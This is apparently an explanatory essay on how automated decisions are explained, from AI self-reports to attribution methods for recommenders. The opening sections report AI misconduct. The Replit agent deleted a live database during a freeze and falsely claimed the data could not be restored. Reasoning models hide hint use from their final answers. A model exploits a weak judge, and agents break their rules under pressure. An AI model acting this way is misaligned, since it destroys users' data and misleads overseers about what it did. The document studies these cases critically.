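A system may have the relevant information and still leave it out of its answer. Young gave 12 open reasoning models questions with misleading hints and found 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. Both contained such words in 32.4 per cent of cases, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. The share of cases with such words only in the chain of thought varied widely between models, from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

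The models usually acknowledged a hint openly when it was a professor's opinion, but when it was information they weren't supposed to have, such as a leaked answer key, they mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 62.7 per cent of cases. Young suspects that this is a by-product of training that rewards only the final answer, and doesn't regard it as deliberate deception. The method is crude, since it searches for words like "professor" and "leaked", and the models might have chosen some of those wrong answers without a hint. But if the figures are even roughly right, an operator who keeps only the final answers will lose much of the evidence.

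Asking a language model to explain an error can also lead it to justify the error. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) had three older language models explain the actions of another program, including 20 that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. With so few cases, the differences between the models mean little. The models quoted numbers from the data accurately, which would have made the flaws in their justifications harder to notice.

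The best-known confession by an AI system mixed truth with error. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies after he had declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during the freeze. The agent admitted to running unauthorised commands, called this "a catastrophic failure on my part", and said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

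The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered the data himself. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, still reports permanent data loss and says that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. The agent had written another questionable apology earlier in the experiment, at Lemkin's request, and he said that it contained lies or half-truths.

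The agent therefore described the breach correctly but was wrong about the remedy. It gave panic as the cause, as a person might in that situation, but nothing in the reports shows that this describes anything that happened inside the model. Lemkin's question already contained the accusation, so he learned little from the agent's admission. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements.

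Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful answer. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible", and that the company was now separating the two automatically. NDTV reports that he also pointed to the backups, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an inquiry into what had happened. Masad attributed the error to the access Replit had given the agent. Lemkin could check whether the company had fixed that, but he could not check a report of panic in the same way.

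Developers are trying to train models to be more candid. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, follows its answer with a "confession". The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

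In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence. It then admitted in its confession that the count was wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just the faulty ones, so if the model had misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess 8.8 per cent of its faults. OpenAI also used a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to score well.

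Nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. That is reassuring about deception, but systems also fail to detect many of the errors that people complain about. A confession also shows whether the model broke an instruction, but not much about why. If the operator chose the wrong objective, a system that pursues it has followed its instructions and has no violation to report. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and presents it as a way to detect bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

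### Whether an apology changes later behaviour

When an employee apologises and promises to be more careful, the promise carries some weight because she will remember it and others may hold her to it. Many AI systems remember nothing once a conversation ends. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises that a system cannot keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't run until the user writes again. They gave four small open models 293 requests, such as for reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of replies contained an impossible promise or falsely reported that the task was done. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did this in 4.4 per cent of replies.

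None of those requests was for an apology, but "I won't make that mistake again" is an equally empty promise if nothing carries over to the next conversation. Telling the models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved the open models' failures on impossible tasks. An operator could give a chatbot the same kind of information before letting it answer complaints.

An AI system that is able to follow its rules may still break them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to their rules, then pressured them to break those rules. All the agents professed strong commitment, but they broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Those rates are fairly low, but the agents' statements gave no indication of which runs would involve a violation.

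Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied models' apologies using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters told each model how the previous round had ended, let it apologise, and then recorded its next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after rounds in which it had cooperated and the other player had defected, then defected even when its opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after rounds in which both players had cooperated.

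In a second experiment, the models could compensate for defecting by taking on some of the other player's penalty. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so, both sides cooperated in the next round, but this did not happen with Claude and Mistral. Even an apology that added to the model's own penalty therefore did not reliably predict cooperation. However, each model played against a copy of itself in isolated rounds, so it had no reputation to protect, and customers' complaints are rarely much like this game.

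A model's perceptive explanation of its mistake is poor evidence that its judgement has improved. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The models were then told the correct ages and explained their guesses. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using words like "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet when guessing without any context, it was the least accurate of the six, at 23 per cent, and the most confident, at 88 per cent. The study used only three short texts, and the sessions shared no memory, so the model had no chance to learn from its own criticism.

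*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can train a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour, or train its behaviour to match its descriptions. The second approach could make an apology lead to a change in behaviour, but only if the developer carries out the training and checks the result. When Replit separated its databases, it made a firmer commitment than anything its agent wrote, because the separation restricts later agents whatever they promise. In practice, then, the operator has to make the promise, and the operator is also the party that a forum can punish for breaking it.

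### Reconstructing the decision from records

The operator can also investigate without asking the system anything. Doing so requires a record of the model version and its settings, the inputs as they were at the time, any documents the system looked up, the candidates it considered, and the rules that turned scores into a result.

Leaving out any of these can produce a false account. Suppose the streaming service noticed its bonus for space films was too high and reduced it from 0.40 to 0.15 a week before the complaint arrived. An employee who reruns the user's history on the current version gets a score of 0.45 and tells her that the service doesn't recommend Y to people like her. The employee is sincere, but the user did see the recommendation. Only rerunning her history on the old version, which gives a score of 0.70, can confirm that the service made it.

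The candidate list matters when the complaint is about something that didn't appear. If the system never selected film Z for scoring, the scores won't show why a user who would have loved it didn't see it. Retrieved documents matter for chatbots that search a company's files before they answer. A chatbot that misstates the refund policy may have invented it, which is a fault in the model, or copied it correctly from an outdated page, which is a fault in the data. The customer can't tell which happened from the answer alone.

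The operator can use the records to rerun the decision with one input changed. In the film example, however, removing one film at a time would mislead an investigator. Either space film earns the full bonus, so Y would appear every time and the investigator would conclude that no film was responsible. To find the cause, the investigator has to remove A and B together. The user can help because she knows that her brother watched both space films, which the operator doesn't know. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so the investigator may need to run each version many times and compare how often the error occurs.

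Reruns are a good way to find wrong data and can help find a wrong inference, but they can't show why the operator chose to reward watching time or what risks it knowingly accepted. Evidence of those decisions is in design documents, test results and the messages approving the release. After the Replit deletion, a log could have shown which commands the agent ran, but only Replit's staff could explain why the agent had been able to reach live data.

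The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the records it needs to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot explains that a decision usually passes through a chain of companies. An employer that rejects a candidate may be using a vendor's hiring software, which calls a third company's model running on a fourth company's servers. Businesses often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Suppliers also update or replace their models, so a system the employer tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, it may be impossible to establish which version of the system rejected the candidate.

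Some of the reasons operators don't keep full records are practical. A recommender that scores thousands of titles for every request would need a great deal of storage to keep every candidate list, and detailed viewing histories are a privacy risk. An operator might reasonably keep full records for only a few months, or only for decisions with serious consequences. It may also prefer to have no records if a complainant would need them to prove her case. An operator that buys its model can at least insist, before signing the contract, on version numbers, notice of changes and a way to rerun old decisions.

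An operator with records can still be biased, and may stop investigating as soon as it finds a convenient data fault. But records, unlike a confession, let someone else repeat the rerun and possibly get a different answer. The system's own account can still help by suggesting which input to test. Li and colleagues similarly recommend checking their trained models' explanations, which are quick to obtain, against experiments when the stakes are high.

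## How the causes of a recommendation are computed

An operator that has kept the necessary records can rerun a recommendation with parts of the user's history removed and see what changes. If the history contains only four films, the operator can easily try every combination. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven explanation methods partly on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings, where the average user had about 95 films in their history. That is too many to try every combination, so post-hoc methods take shortcuts. Most score each film's contribution to the recommendation, while some identify a set of films that mattered together.

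We can check their answers against the invented recommender. As before, film Y starts at 0.20, gains 0.40 for either or both of the space films A and B, and gains 0.10 for the romance C. The cartoon D adds nothing, and the total of 0.70 passes the cut-off of 0.50.

### Similarity to the recommended film

The method that needs the least computation compares each past film with Y and picks the closest one. A program describes every film by a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. This takes one short calculation per film and requires only descriptions of the films, not access to the recommender.

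Some older recommenders choose films by their similarity to ones the user liked, so an explanation that cites those liked films is faithful. *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) points out that such systems are explainable by design but generally predict less well than models that represent users and films with learned numbers.

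For any other recommender, similarity is only a guess about what the model did. If Y is a cartoon, D may well be the most similar film, even though D added nothing to the score.

### Leaving out one film at a time

Leave-one-out tests the recommender directly. Deleting A, B or D alone leaves Y at 0.70, while deleting C alone lowers it to 0.60. The attributions are therefore 0.10 for C and 0 for A, B and D.

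Anyone who can submit altered histories and read the scores can run the test. For a user with 95 films, it takes 96 scorings, including the original. The method fails when films can substitute for each other, as A and B do here. The whole history raised Y's score by 0.50 above its starting point, but the four attributions add up to only 0.10, and the romance looks like the only cause.

"Leaving out" a film can also mean two things, depending on the recommender. If the recommender takes the history as an input, the tester can delete a film from the history and keep the model as it is. But some recommenders store a learned list of numbers for each user, and the history affects that list only through training. The tester then has to delete the film from the training data and retrain the model, once for every film. Randomness in training can hide a small effect, so when Cheng and colleagues needed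 a true value to compare against, they retrained several times and averaged the results.

### A simple model of nearby histories

LIME, published in 2016, is a general method for approximating a complicated model near one input. Nóbrega and Marinho adapted it to recommenders in 2019 as LIME-RS. LIME-RS makes many altered copies of the user's history by deleting films at random, and the recommender scores Y for each copy. LIME-RS then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real history. The formula has one coefficient per film, and these coefficients are the attributions.

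Suppose the program deletes each film half the time and weights all the copies equally. With enough copies, the formula for the invented recommender is

score of Y ≈ 0.30 + 0.20 (if A) + 0.20 (if B) + 0.10 (if C)

This linear formula credits the space films, which leave-one-out failed to do, but its predictions are wrong for every possible history because a linear formula cannot represent "A or B or both". It predicts 0.80 instead of 0.70 for the real history, 0.30 instead of 0.20 for an empty one, and 0.50 instead of 0.60 for one containing only A.

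The coefficients also depend on how many films the program deletes. A matters only when B is missing. If the program keeps each film with probability p, A's coefficient is therefore 0.40 × (1 − p). Deleting half the films gives 0.20. Deleting one film in ten gives 0.04, which makes the romance look more than twice as important as either space film. Giving more weight to nearby copies has much the same effect as deleting fewer films. Neither setting is wrong, but an operator that reports only the coefficients hides a choice that can reverse their order.

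LIME-RS needs no more access than leave-one-out, and whoever runs it chooses the number of scorings. With too few copies, though, two runs on the same history can give noticeably different coefficients.

### Shapley values

In the 1950s the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide what a group earns among its members. To apply it here, imagine adding the user's films to an empty history one at a time, in a random order, and crediting each film with the change in score when it arrives. A film's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

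φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here i is the film, n is the number of films in the history, and v(S) is Y's score when the history contains only the films in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out film i, and s is the number of films in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the films in which exactly the films in S come before i.

Film A adds 0.40 if B is not already in the set, and otherwise nothing. Four sets leave out both A and B: the empty set, C alone, D alone, and C with D. Their fractions are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 1/2, so A's value is 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.20. B's value is also 0.20. C always adds 0.10 and D never adds anything. The four values total 0.50, which is the difference between the score of 0.70 and Y's score of 0.20 with an empty history.

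The full calculation needs a score for every subset of the history. A history of four films has 16 subsets, but one of 95 films has about 4 × 10²⁸, so practical versions approximate. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP4Rec uses clustering and sampling, while DeepSHAP estimates the values from signals passed back through a neural network. DeepSHAP is faster but requires access to the model's internals.

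A user who wants to get rid of Y can't tell from the Shapley values, even exact ones, whether deleting A would work. A different recommender, in which A and B each add 0.20 independently, would have the same four Shapley values and again give Y a score of 0.70. Deleting A has no effect in the original recommender, but in this one it would lower the score to 0.50, which does not exceed the cut-off, so Y would disappear.

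### Counterfactual sets

That user needs a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. More generally, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to a score, and other values of those variables that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same.

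Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues call the altered situation the "closest possible world", an idea from philosophical work on counterfactuals, including David Lewis's. They also draw on a theory of knowledge in which a belief is "sensitive" if the person would not hold it if it were false. In their version, a fact explains someone's belief if the person would not hold the belief without that fact, even if the belief is not sensible. Someone might trust a stranger only because the stranger is a Capricorn, and the star sign would still explain the trust. In the same way, a counterfactual explanation can accurately describe a bad lending rule. The bank can also give such an explanation without revealing how its model works.

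For recommenders, the changes are usually deletions from the history. Let H be the history and K the number of places in the displayed list. A counterfactual set E is a set of past items for which

E ⊆ H and rank of Y given (H without E) > K

The explanation is the smallest such set. Some methods also name the film that would replace Y, and then require only that Y's score fall below that film's. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the service recommended *John Wick* because the user liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would otherwise have recommended *Mean Girls*.

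In the invented recommender, Y drops out when its score is 0.50 or less. No single deletion lowers the score that far. Of the six possible pairs, only deleting A and B is enough, which lowers the score to 0.30. Deleting A and C, for example, leaves it at 0.60. The smallest counterfactual set is therefore A and B, which excludes C, the only film that received any credit under leave-one-out.

A complete search needs only the ability to submit altered histories, but the number of sets to test grows quickly. A history of 95 films contains 4,465 pairs and 138,415 sets of three. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026), which looks for items that led a system to recommend something to several people at once, compared faster searches by the number of calls they made to the recommender and the size of the sets they found. On Amazon data, one strategy found sets averaging 2.4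 items with about 688 calls, while another made only 105 calls but found sets averaging about 12 items.

The smallest set may not be the most useful. Wachter and colleagues note that some facts are harder to change than others, and suggest offering several counterfactuals. A user might rather delete three films she disliked than one favourite.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate what retraining without a particular rating would do. Training chooses the parameters that minimise the average error, or loss, over n past ratings. If one rating z counted for slightly less, the best parameters would shift slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of that shift. Cheng and colleagues extend the tiny shift to a complete removal of the rating:

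change in prediction ≈ (1/n) × ∇g · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, ∇L(z) describes how quickly the loss on the rating changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates how the rating shifts the parameters, and ∇g describes how the prediction changes with that shift.

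For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries and inverting it takes roughly p³ operations. A standard method avoids the inversion, but Cheng and colleagues found that it could still take up to an hour to explain one prediction on MovieLens 1M. Their Fast Influence Analysis (FIA) uses the structure of the simplest learned recommenders, which make a prediction by multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a list for the film. The prediction uses no other parameters, and only ratings by that user or of that film directly affect the two lists. FIA therefore ignores all other parameters and ratings, which typically leaves a few hundred ratings instead of a million. FIA took less than five seconds in every setting they tested.

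To check the estimates, Cheng and colleagues removed the most influential rating for each of 100 predictions and retrained the model. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.98 or higher for the simple recommender and 0.92 or higher for a neural one, where FIA also ignores changes in the network that all users share. They tested only the largest effects because randomness in training would have obscured smaller ones, so these figures are weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is accurate.

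One of their examples shows how easily a reader could misinterpret the output. The model predicted that a user would give *The Lion King* 4.04 stars out of 5, and FIA listed the six past ratings that had most raised or lowered that prediction. Four of the six were three-star ratings, including one for *A Close Shave*, that lowered the prediction, so removing any of them would have raised it. The largest effect was only 0.036 of a star. Yet Cheng and colleagues suggest telling the user that the prediction was 4.04 "mostly because of" these six ratings.

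ACCENT uses the same estimates to find counterfactual sets. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) realised in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* that a film the user has watched affects a ranking only if it changes the gap between the scores of the recommended film and a rival. For each rival in the original top 5, 10 or 20, ACCENT estimates how much each watched film contributes to this gap. It then adds films to a set, starting with the largest contributor, until their combined contribution exceeds the gap. ACCENT returns the smallest of these sets. In one example, if the user had not watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*, the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil* instead of *The Godfather II*.

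Adding up separate contributions can miss an explanation when films overlap. Suppose the invented recommender has a second candidate, Z, that scores 0.55 whatever the user has watched. Y leads Z by 0.15. If ACCENT's estimates matched the leave-one-out results, it would add C, reducing the gap to 0.05, and then stop without an explanation because no other film would appear to contribute anything. Yet deleting both A and B would lower Y's score to 0.30, well below Z's.

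Tran and colleagues report that ACCENT sometimes makes the opposite error, overestimating the effect of removing a set of films and stopping its search too early. When they deleted the chosen films and retrained, the predicted replacement appeared about 57 per cent of the time for one neural recommender and 82 per cent for another. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) similarly warns that ACCENT's step-by-step search can produce smaller sets but with more errors.

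Both FIA and ACCENT need the model's parameters, its derivatives and the training data. An operator has these, but a user or an outside researcher normally doesn't.

### A second network that learns to explain

All the methods so far except similarity start afresh for each recommendation. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2024) introduced LXR, which instead trains a second neural network to produce explanations. This explainer takes a user's history and a recommended film, and outputs a mask, which gives each past film a number between 0 and 1 representing its importance.

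The recommender takes part in the training, but its own parameters stay fixed. It scores Y once using the films that the mask selects and once using the rest. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, who build on LXR, use a training objective with terms of this kind. For a single recommendation and a mask made up only of zeros and ones, a simple version is

loss = −ln(score from selected films) + ln(score from the rest) + λ × (number of selected films)

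Training lowers the loss. The first term favours films that are enough to keep Y's score high, the second favours films whose absence lowers that score, and the third favours short explanations.

The best mask depends on the weight λ. In the invented recommender, selecting A and B gives a score of 0.60 from the selected films and 0.30 from the rest. With λ = 0.7 the loss is 0.71, compared with about 0.85 for A, B and C or for A alone, so the best mask selects A and B. With λ = 0.1 the best mask also includes the romance. With λ = 1 it contains only one of the two space films, and deleting that film would leave Y where it was. Someone has to choose λ before the explainer processes any user's data, and the user sees only the resulting list.

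The trained explainer can produce a mask almost instantly. But training it requires access to the recommender's derivatives and to many users' histories, and the operator will probably have to retrain it after each update to the recommender. The mask is also only the second network's prediction. To check it for this user, somebody has to delete the selected films and score Y again.

Varasteh and colleagues extend LXR to explain why one film ranks above another. The simplest of their three versions runs an existing LXR explainer on both films. For each film the user has watched, it then multiplies that film's importance for the higher-ranked film by one minus its importance for the lower-ranked one. A watched film scores highly only if it was important for the first and not the second. This version needs no further training, whereas the other two train an explainer specifically for comparisons.

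### Following a path from another history

Derivatives, which measure how much a score would change if an input changed slightly, can also fail to measure a film's importance when films overlap. To calculate them for the invented recommender, we let a, b and c take any value from 0 to 1 and replace "A or B or both" with a + b − ab, which equals 1 whenever a or b is 1. The derivative of Y's score with respect to a is then 0.40 × (1 − b), which is 0 because the user has watched B and b is therefore 1.

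Path integration avoids this by adding up derivatives along a route from some other history, the baseline, to the real one. SPINRec, which Barkan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, applies the technique to recommenders. If x is the real history and z the baseline, film i's attribution is

m(i) = (x(i) − z(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dt

where f is the score of Y, and the derivative is taken at the intermediate history z + t(x − z) as t runs from 0 to 1. The attributions add up to the difference between the score of the real history and the score of the baseline.

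Along the route from an empty history, a and b both equal t. A's attribution is the integral of 0.40 × (1 − t), which is 0.20. B also gets 0.20, C gets 0.10 and D gets 0, the same as their Shapley values.

But an empty history is a poor baseline for a real recommender. Any film the user hasn't watched is 0 in both histories, so x(i) − z(i) is 0 and the film gets no credit, even though modern recommenders do use information about what people haven't watched. Suppose the invented service also lowered Y's score by 0.10 for anyone who had watched a fifth film, E. This user's score would be 0.10 higher than that of an otherwise identical user who had watched E, but an empty baseline would give E no credit. If the baseline is another user's history that does contain E, then x(i) − z(i) is −1, the derivative is −0.10, and E correctly receives 0.10. Barkan and colleagues add that a user with no history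 is unrealistic and can produce weak or misleading derivatives. They compare this to a known problem in image recognition, where a black baseline image distorts the explanation of dark areas.

SPINRec samples real users' histories as baselines and calculates a set of attributions from each. It tests each set by altering the history of the user who received the recommendation and rescoring the item, then keeps the set that does best on a chosen measure of faithfulness. In testing, the benefit of adding baselines levelled off at around ten. Because SPINRec selects explanations by their test results, a fair evaluation also needs measures not used in the selection.

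The choice of baseline affects what the numbers mean as well as how accurate they are. If the sampled user had watched B and C, that user's score for Y would also be 0.70, and every attribution would be 0. This correctly explains why the two users got the same score, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why Y appeared. SPINRec also needs derivatives, which it evaluates at histories where a film is, say, 40 per cent watched. The recommender is usually trained only on zeros and ones, so its behaviour in between may be somewhat arbitrary.

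### Why the answers differ

None of these methods has made an arithmetical mistake about the invented recommender. They measure different things:

| Method | A | B | C | D | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | The fall in score if only this film were missing |
| LIME-RS, deleting half the films | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | The average effect of this film across altered histories |
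| Shapley values | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | This film's share of the 0.50 that the history added |
| Smallest counterfactual set | In | In | Out | Out | The films that must all go for Y to disappear |

If every film contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the first three rows would be identical. They differ because A and B can replace each other. Such overlaps are common in real histories, since people tend to watch many films of the same kind. The fourth row would differ anyway, because it depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.65, deleting C alone would remove Y.

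An engineer who wants to know what the model relies on will probably prefer Shapley values, and a user who wants to remove Y needs the counterfactual set. But the plainest true account of the rule is "Y appeared because you watched A or B, and either would have been enough", which is not in any row of the table. An operator could also choose whichever method gives the most convenient answer. To avoid discussing its bonus for space films, it can truthfully report that the romance was the only film whose removal would have lowered the score.

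The methods also differ in how much of the system they can cover. Leave-one-out, LIME-RS, Shapley values and a direct search for counterfactual sets can treat the whole service as a black box, including any rules that reorder the list after scoring. Influence functions, LXR and SPINRec rely on derivatives, which a rule such as "put an advertisement in third place" doesn't have. These methods may therefore explain a film's score perfectly without explaining its position in the list.

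### Paths through a knowledge graph

Another kind of explanation uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links films to their directors, actors and genres. A program looks for a chain of links from the user to the recommended film. For example, the user watched film A, and its director also made film Y, the recommended one. The resulting explanation is easy to read and can include facts missing from the user's history. The method requires a knowledge graph, and searching the graph becomes harder as the number of links grows.

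But a chain of facts can be true without having caused the recommendation. The director made both films whether or not the recommender considered directors. The explanation is faithful only if the recommender used the path, or if removing the link changes the score. Tran and colleagues also object that users may be unable to act on such paths, and that the paths can raise privacy concerns. For example, a path that runs through another customer's purchases may reveal those purchases.

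Nguyen and colleagues tested a related idea on recommenders that use a network of users and the items they have interacted with. They limited the search for counterfactual sets to the paths connecting the user to the recommended item. This did not consistently help and often did worse than deleting items from the user's own history, probably because the paths left out some influential items.

### The cost for a large service

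Nguyen and colleagues also measured how long each method takes to explain one recommendation from a top-five list. These are the average times in seconds for a simple recommender with learned numbers, on two graphics processors:

| Method | Amazon Fashion | MovieLens 1M | Yahoo Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-RS | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Shapley values (approximate) | 0.111 | 0.732 | 1.254 |
| ACCENT | 0.205 | 0.304 | 0.213 |
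| LXR, after training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Disney's DRanker scores thousands of titles in about 0.05 seconds, so explaining a single title with approximate Shapley values could take far longer than choosing it. Suppose a service displays 100 million pages a day with ten recommendations on each. At the MovieLens speeds, explaining every recommendation with Shapley values would require about 8,500 such machines running continuously, while LXR would require about 23. The real numbers would probably be higher, because the largest of these catalogues has fewer than 5,000 items.

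Recommenders that work on the whole network of users and items are much harder to explain. On the Yahoo data, the methods that finished without advance training took 3.5 to 16 minutes per recommendation, and several others ran out of memory. Searching only the part of the network near the user and the item reduces the computation. In tests on the small Amazon data set, this had little effect on the quality of some methods' explanations but made those of other methods worse.

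An operator can also save money by explaining only the recommendations that users ask about, provided it has kept the history and the model version. Or it can train an explainer in advance, as with LXR, though the training itself takes substantial computing resources. CLEAR, another method that trains in advance, ran out of memory on both MovieLens and Yahoo.

Retraining remains the most direct way to find out how training data affected a recommender. In *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, Salmeron and Arévalo (2026) try to make it practical. They sort users into groups with similar behaviour and items into groups with similar audiences. They then delete a whole group, or all the interactions between one group of users and one group of items, and retrain. The MovieLens 100K dataset has 943 users and 1,682 films, so deleting each user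 and each film in turn would take 2,625 rounds of training. With 12 groups of users and 12 of films, deleting each group and the interactions in each of the 144 pairings takes 168 rounds. Each round can start from the existing model, which makes it quicker.

Salmeron and Arévalo acknowledge that the results depend on how the groups are drawn, and they describe use on much larger services as promising but not yet established. The explanations are also coarser. An engineer might learn that one group's ratings of a certain set of films are making recommendations worse, but a user would not learn which of her own films led the system to recommend Y.

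## How computed causes become a sentence for the user

The answer "A 0.20, B 0.20, C 0.10" is of little use to a viewer who wants to know why film Y appeared. The service has to turn those numbers into words, and the wording can omit part of the result or add a claim the calculation doesn't support.

### Fixed templates

Early systems used a program to fill the gap in a template such as "Because you watched ___". *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) describes such templates as closely tied to the model's logic but inflexible. A template can't add invented facts about a film, but it gives every cause the same form. In the invented recommender, "Because you watched A" would hide that B alone was enough, and a service that filled the gap using leave-one-out would name only the romance.

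Templates can also label a whole group of titles. *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) describes a homepage of about 40 rows, each with up to 75 videos and a label intended to make the row's theme "transparent". A label may fit some titles in its row much better than others. In Quartz's *Netflix finally explains how its “because you watched” recommendation tool works*, a reporter had watched *The Keepers*, a documentary series about the murder of a nun, and got a row of recommendations that named the series as the reason. The row included *Spotlight*, which also deals with abuse in the Catholic Church, and the sitcom *The Office*. The label may have been accurate, if many people who watch *The Keepers* also watch *The Office*, but the reporter couldn't tell that from the screen.

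### What the large services tell users

Much of what the large services publish describes the system as a whole. Netflix lists the information it uses, including viewing history, ratings, the tastes of similar members, the time of day and the device, and says it gives recent viewing more weight than older viewing. YouTube says its homepage relies mainly on watch history, while its suggestion for the next video depends mainly on the current one. Neither description explains why a user received a particular recommendation.

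TikTok (2022) announced a "Why this video" button that gives reasons for recommending a single video, such as the user's interactions, the accounts they follow, and what is new or popular in their region. These categories are very broad. "User interactions", for example, covers everything a person has watched, liked, shared, commented on or searched for, so it narrows down the cause very little.

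Instagram's labels are more specific. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (Instagram, 2025, updated June 2026) describes an AI-written summary of the topics that shape a user's recommendations. When one of those topics leads to a recommendation, the post carries a label such as "From Running". Instagram doesn't describe how it decides that a topic was responsible, and the topic may be only one influence among many. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that Facebook began accepting instructions in users' own words in October 2026, and that Meta, which owns both Facebook and Instagram, combines them with existing signals. If Instagram does something similar, a post labelled "From Running" could have been recommended mostly for other reasons.

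Trattner also points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it, or want to check whether it is true. "Because you watched" describes the behaviour correctly but omits the service's inference from it, which is often what the user would dispute.

Some services now have language models write the text. On 3 November 2026, Netflix added a tab called AI Discover to its television app (Cobb, 2026, *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App*). The tab initially groups its suggestions under AI-generated themes (Holt, 2026, *Netflix thinks AI might save you from scrolling aimlessly*). YouTube Music gives a written reason for each unfamiliar artist it suggests. Generating these reasons on request would be too slow and expensive, so the service prepares both the suggestions and the reasons in advance (Steele, 2026, *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*). In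 large experiments on live users, the suggestions and reasons together increased both exploration and engagement. This is a good commercial argument for writing reasons, but false reasons might have produced the same increases.

### Summarising a long list of films

A language model could instead put a computed explanation into words. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, tried this with counterfactual sets, the groups of past films whose removal makes a recommendation disappear. They used MovieLens 1M and a neural recommender that compresses each user's history into a short list of numbers. For each user, they used seven methods to search for films whose deletion would push the top recommendation out of the top five. A search that needed more than 50 deletions counted as a failure.

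| Method | Success rate | Average number of films removed | Successes needing fewer than three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 99% | 10.4 | 7% |
| SPINRec | 100% | 12.3 | 5% |
| LXR | 93% | 15.9 | 0% |
| Cosine similarity | 96% | 16.2 | 2% |
| Jaccard similarity | 95% | 16.4 | 2% |
| LIME-RS | 84% | 18.5 | 1% |
| Shapley values | 76% | 20.8 | 1% |

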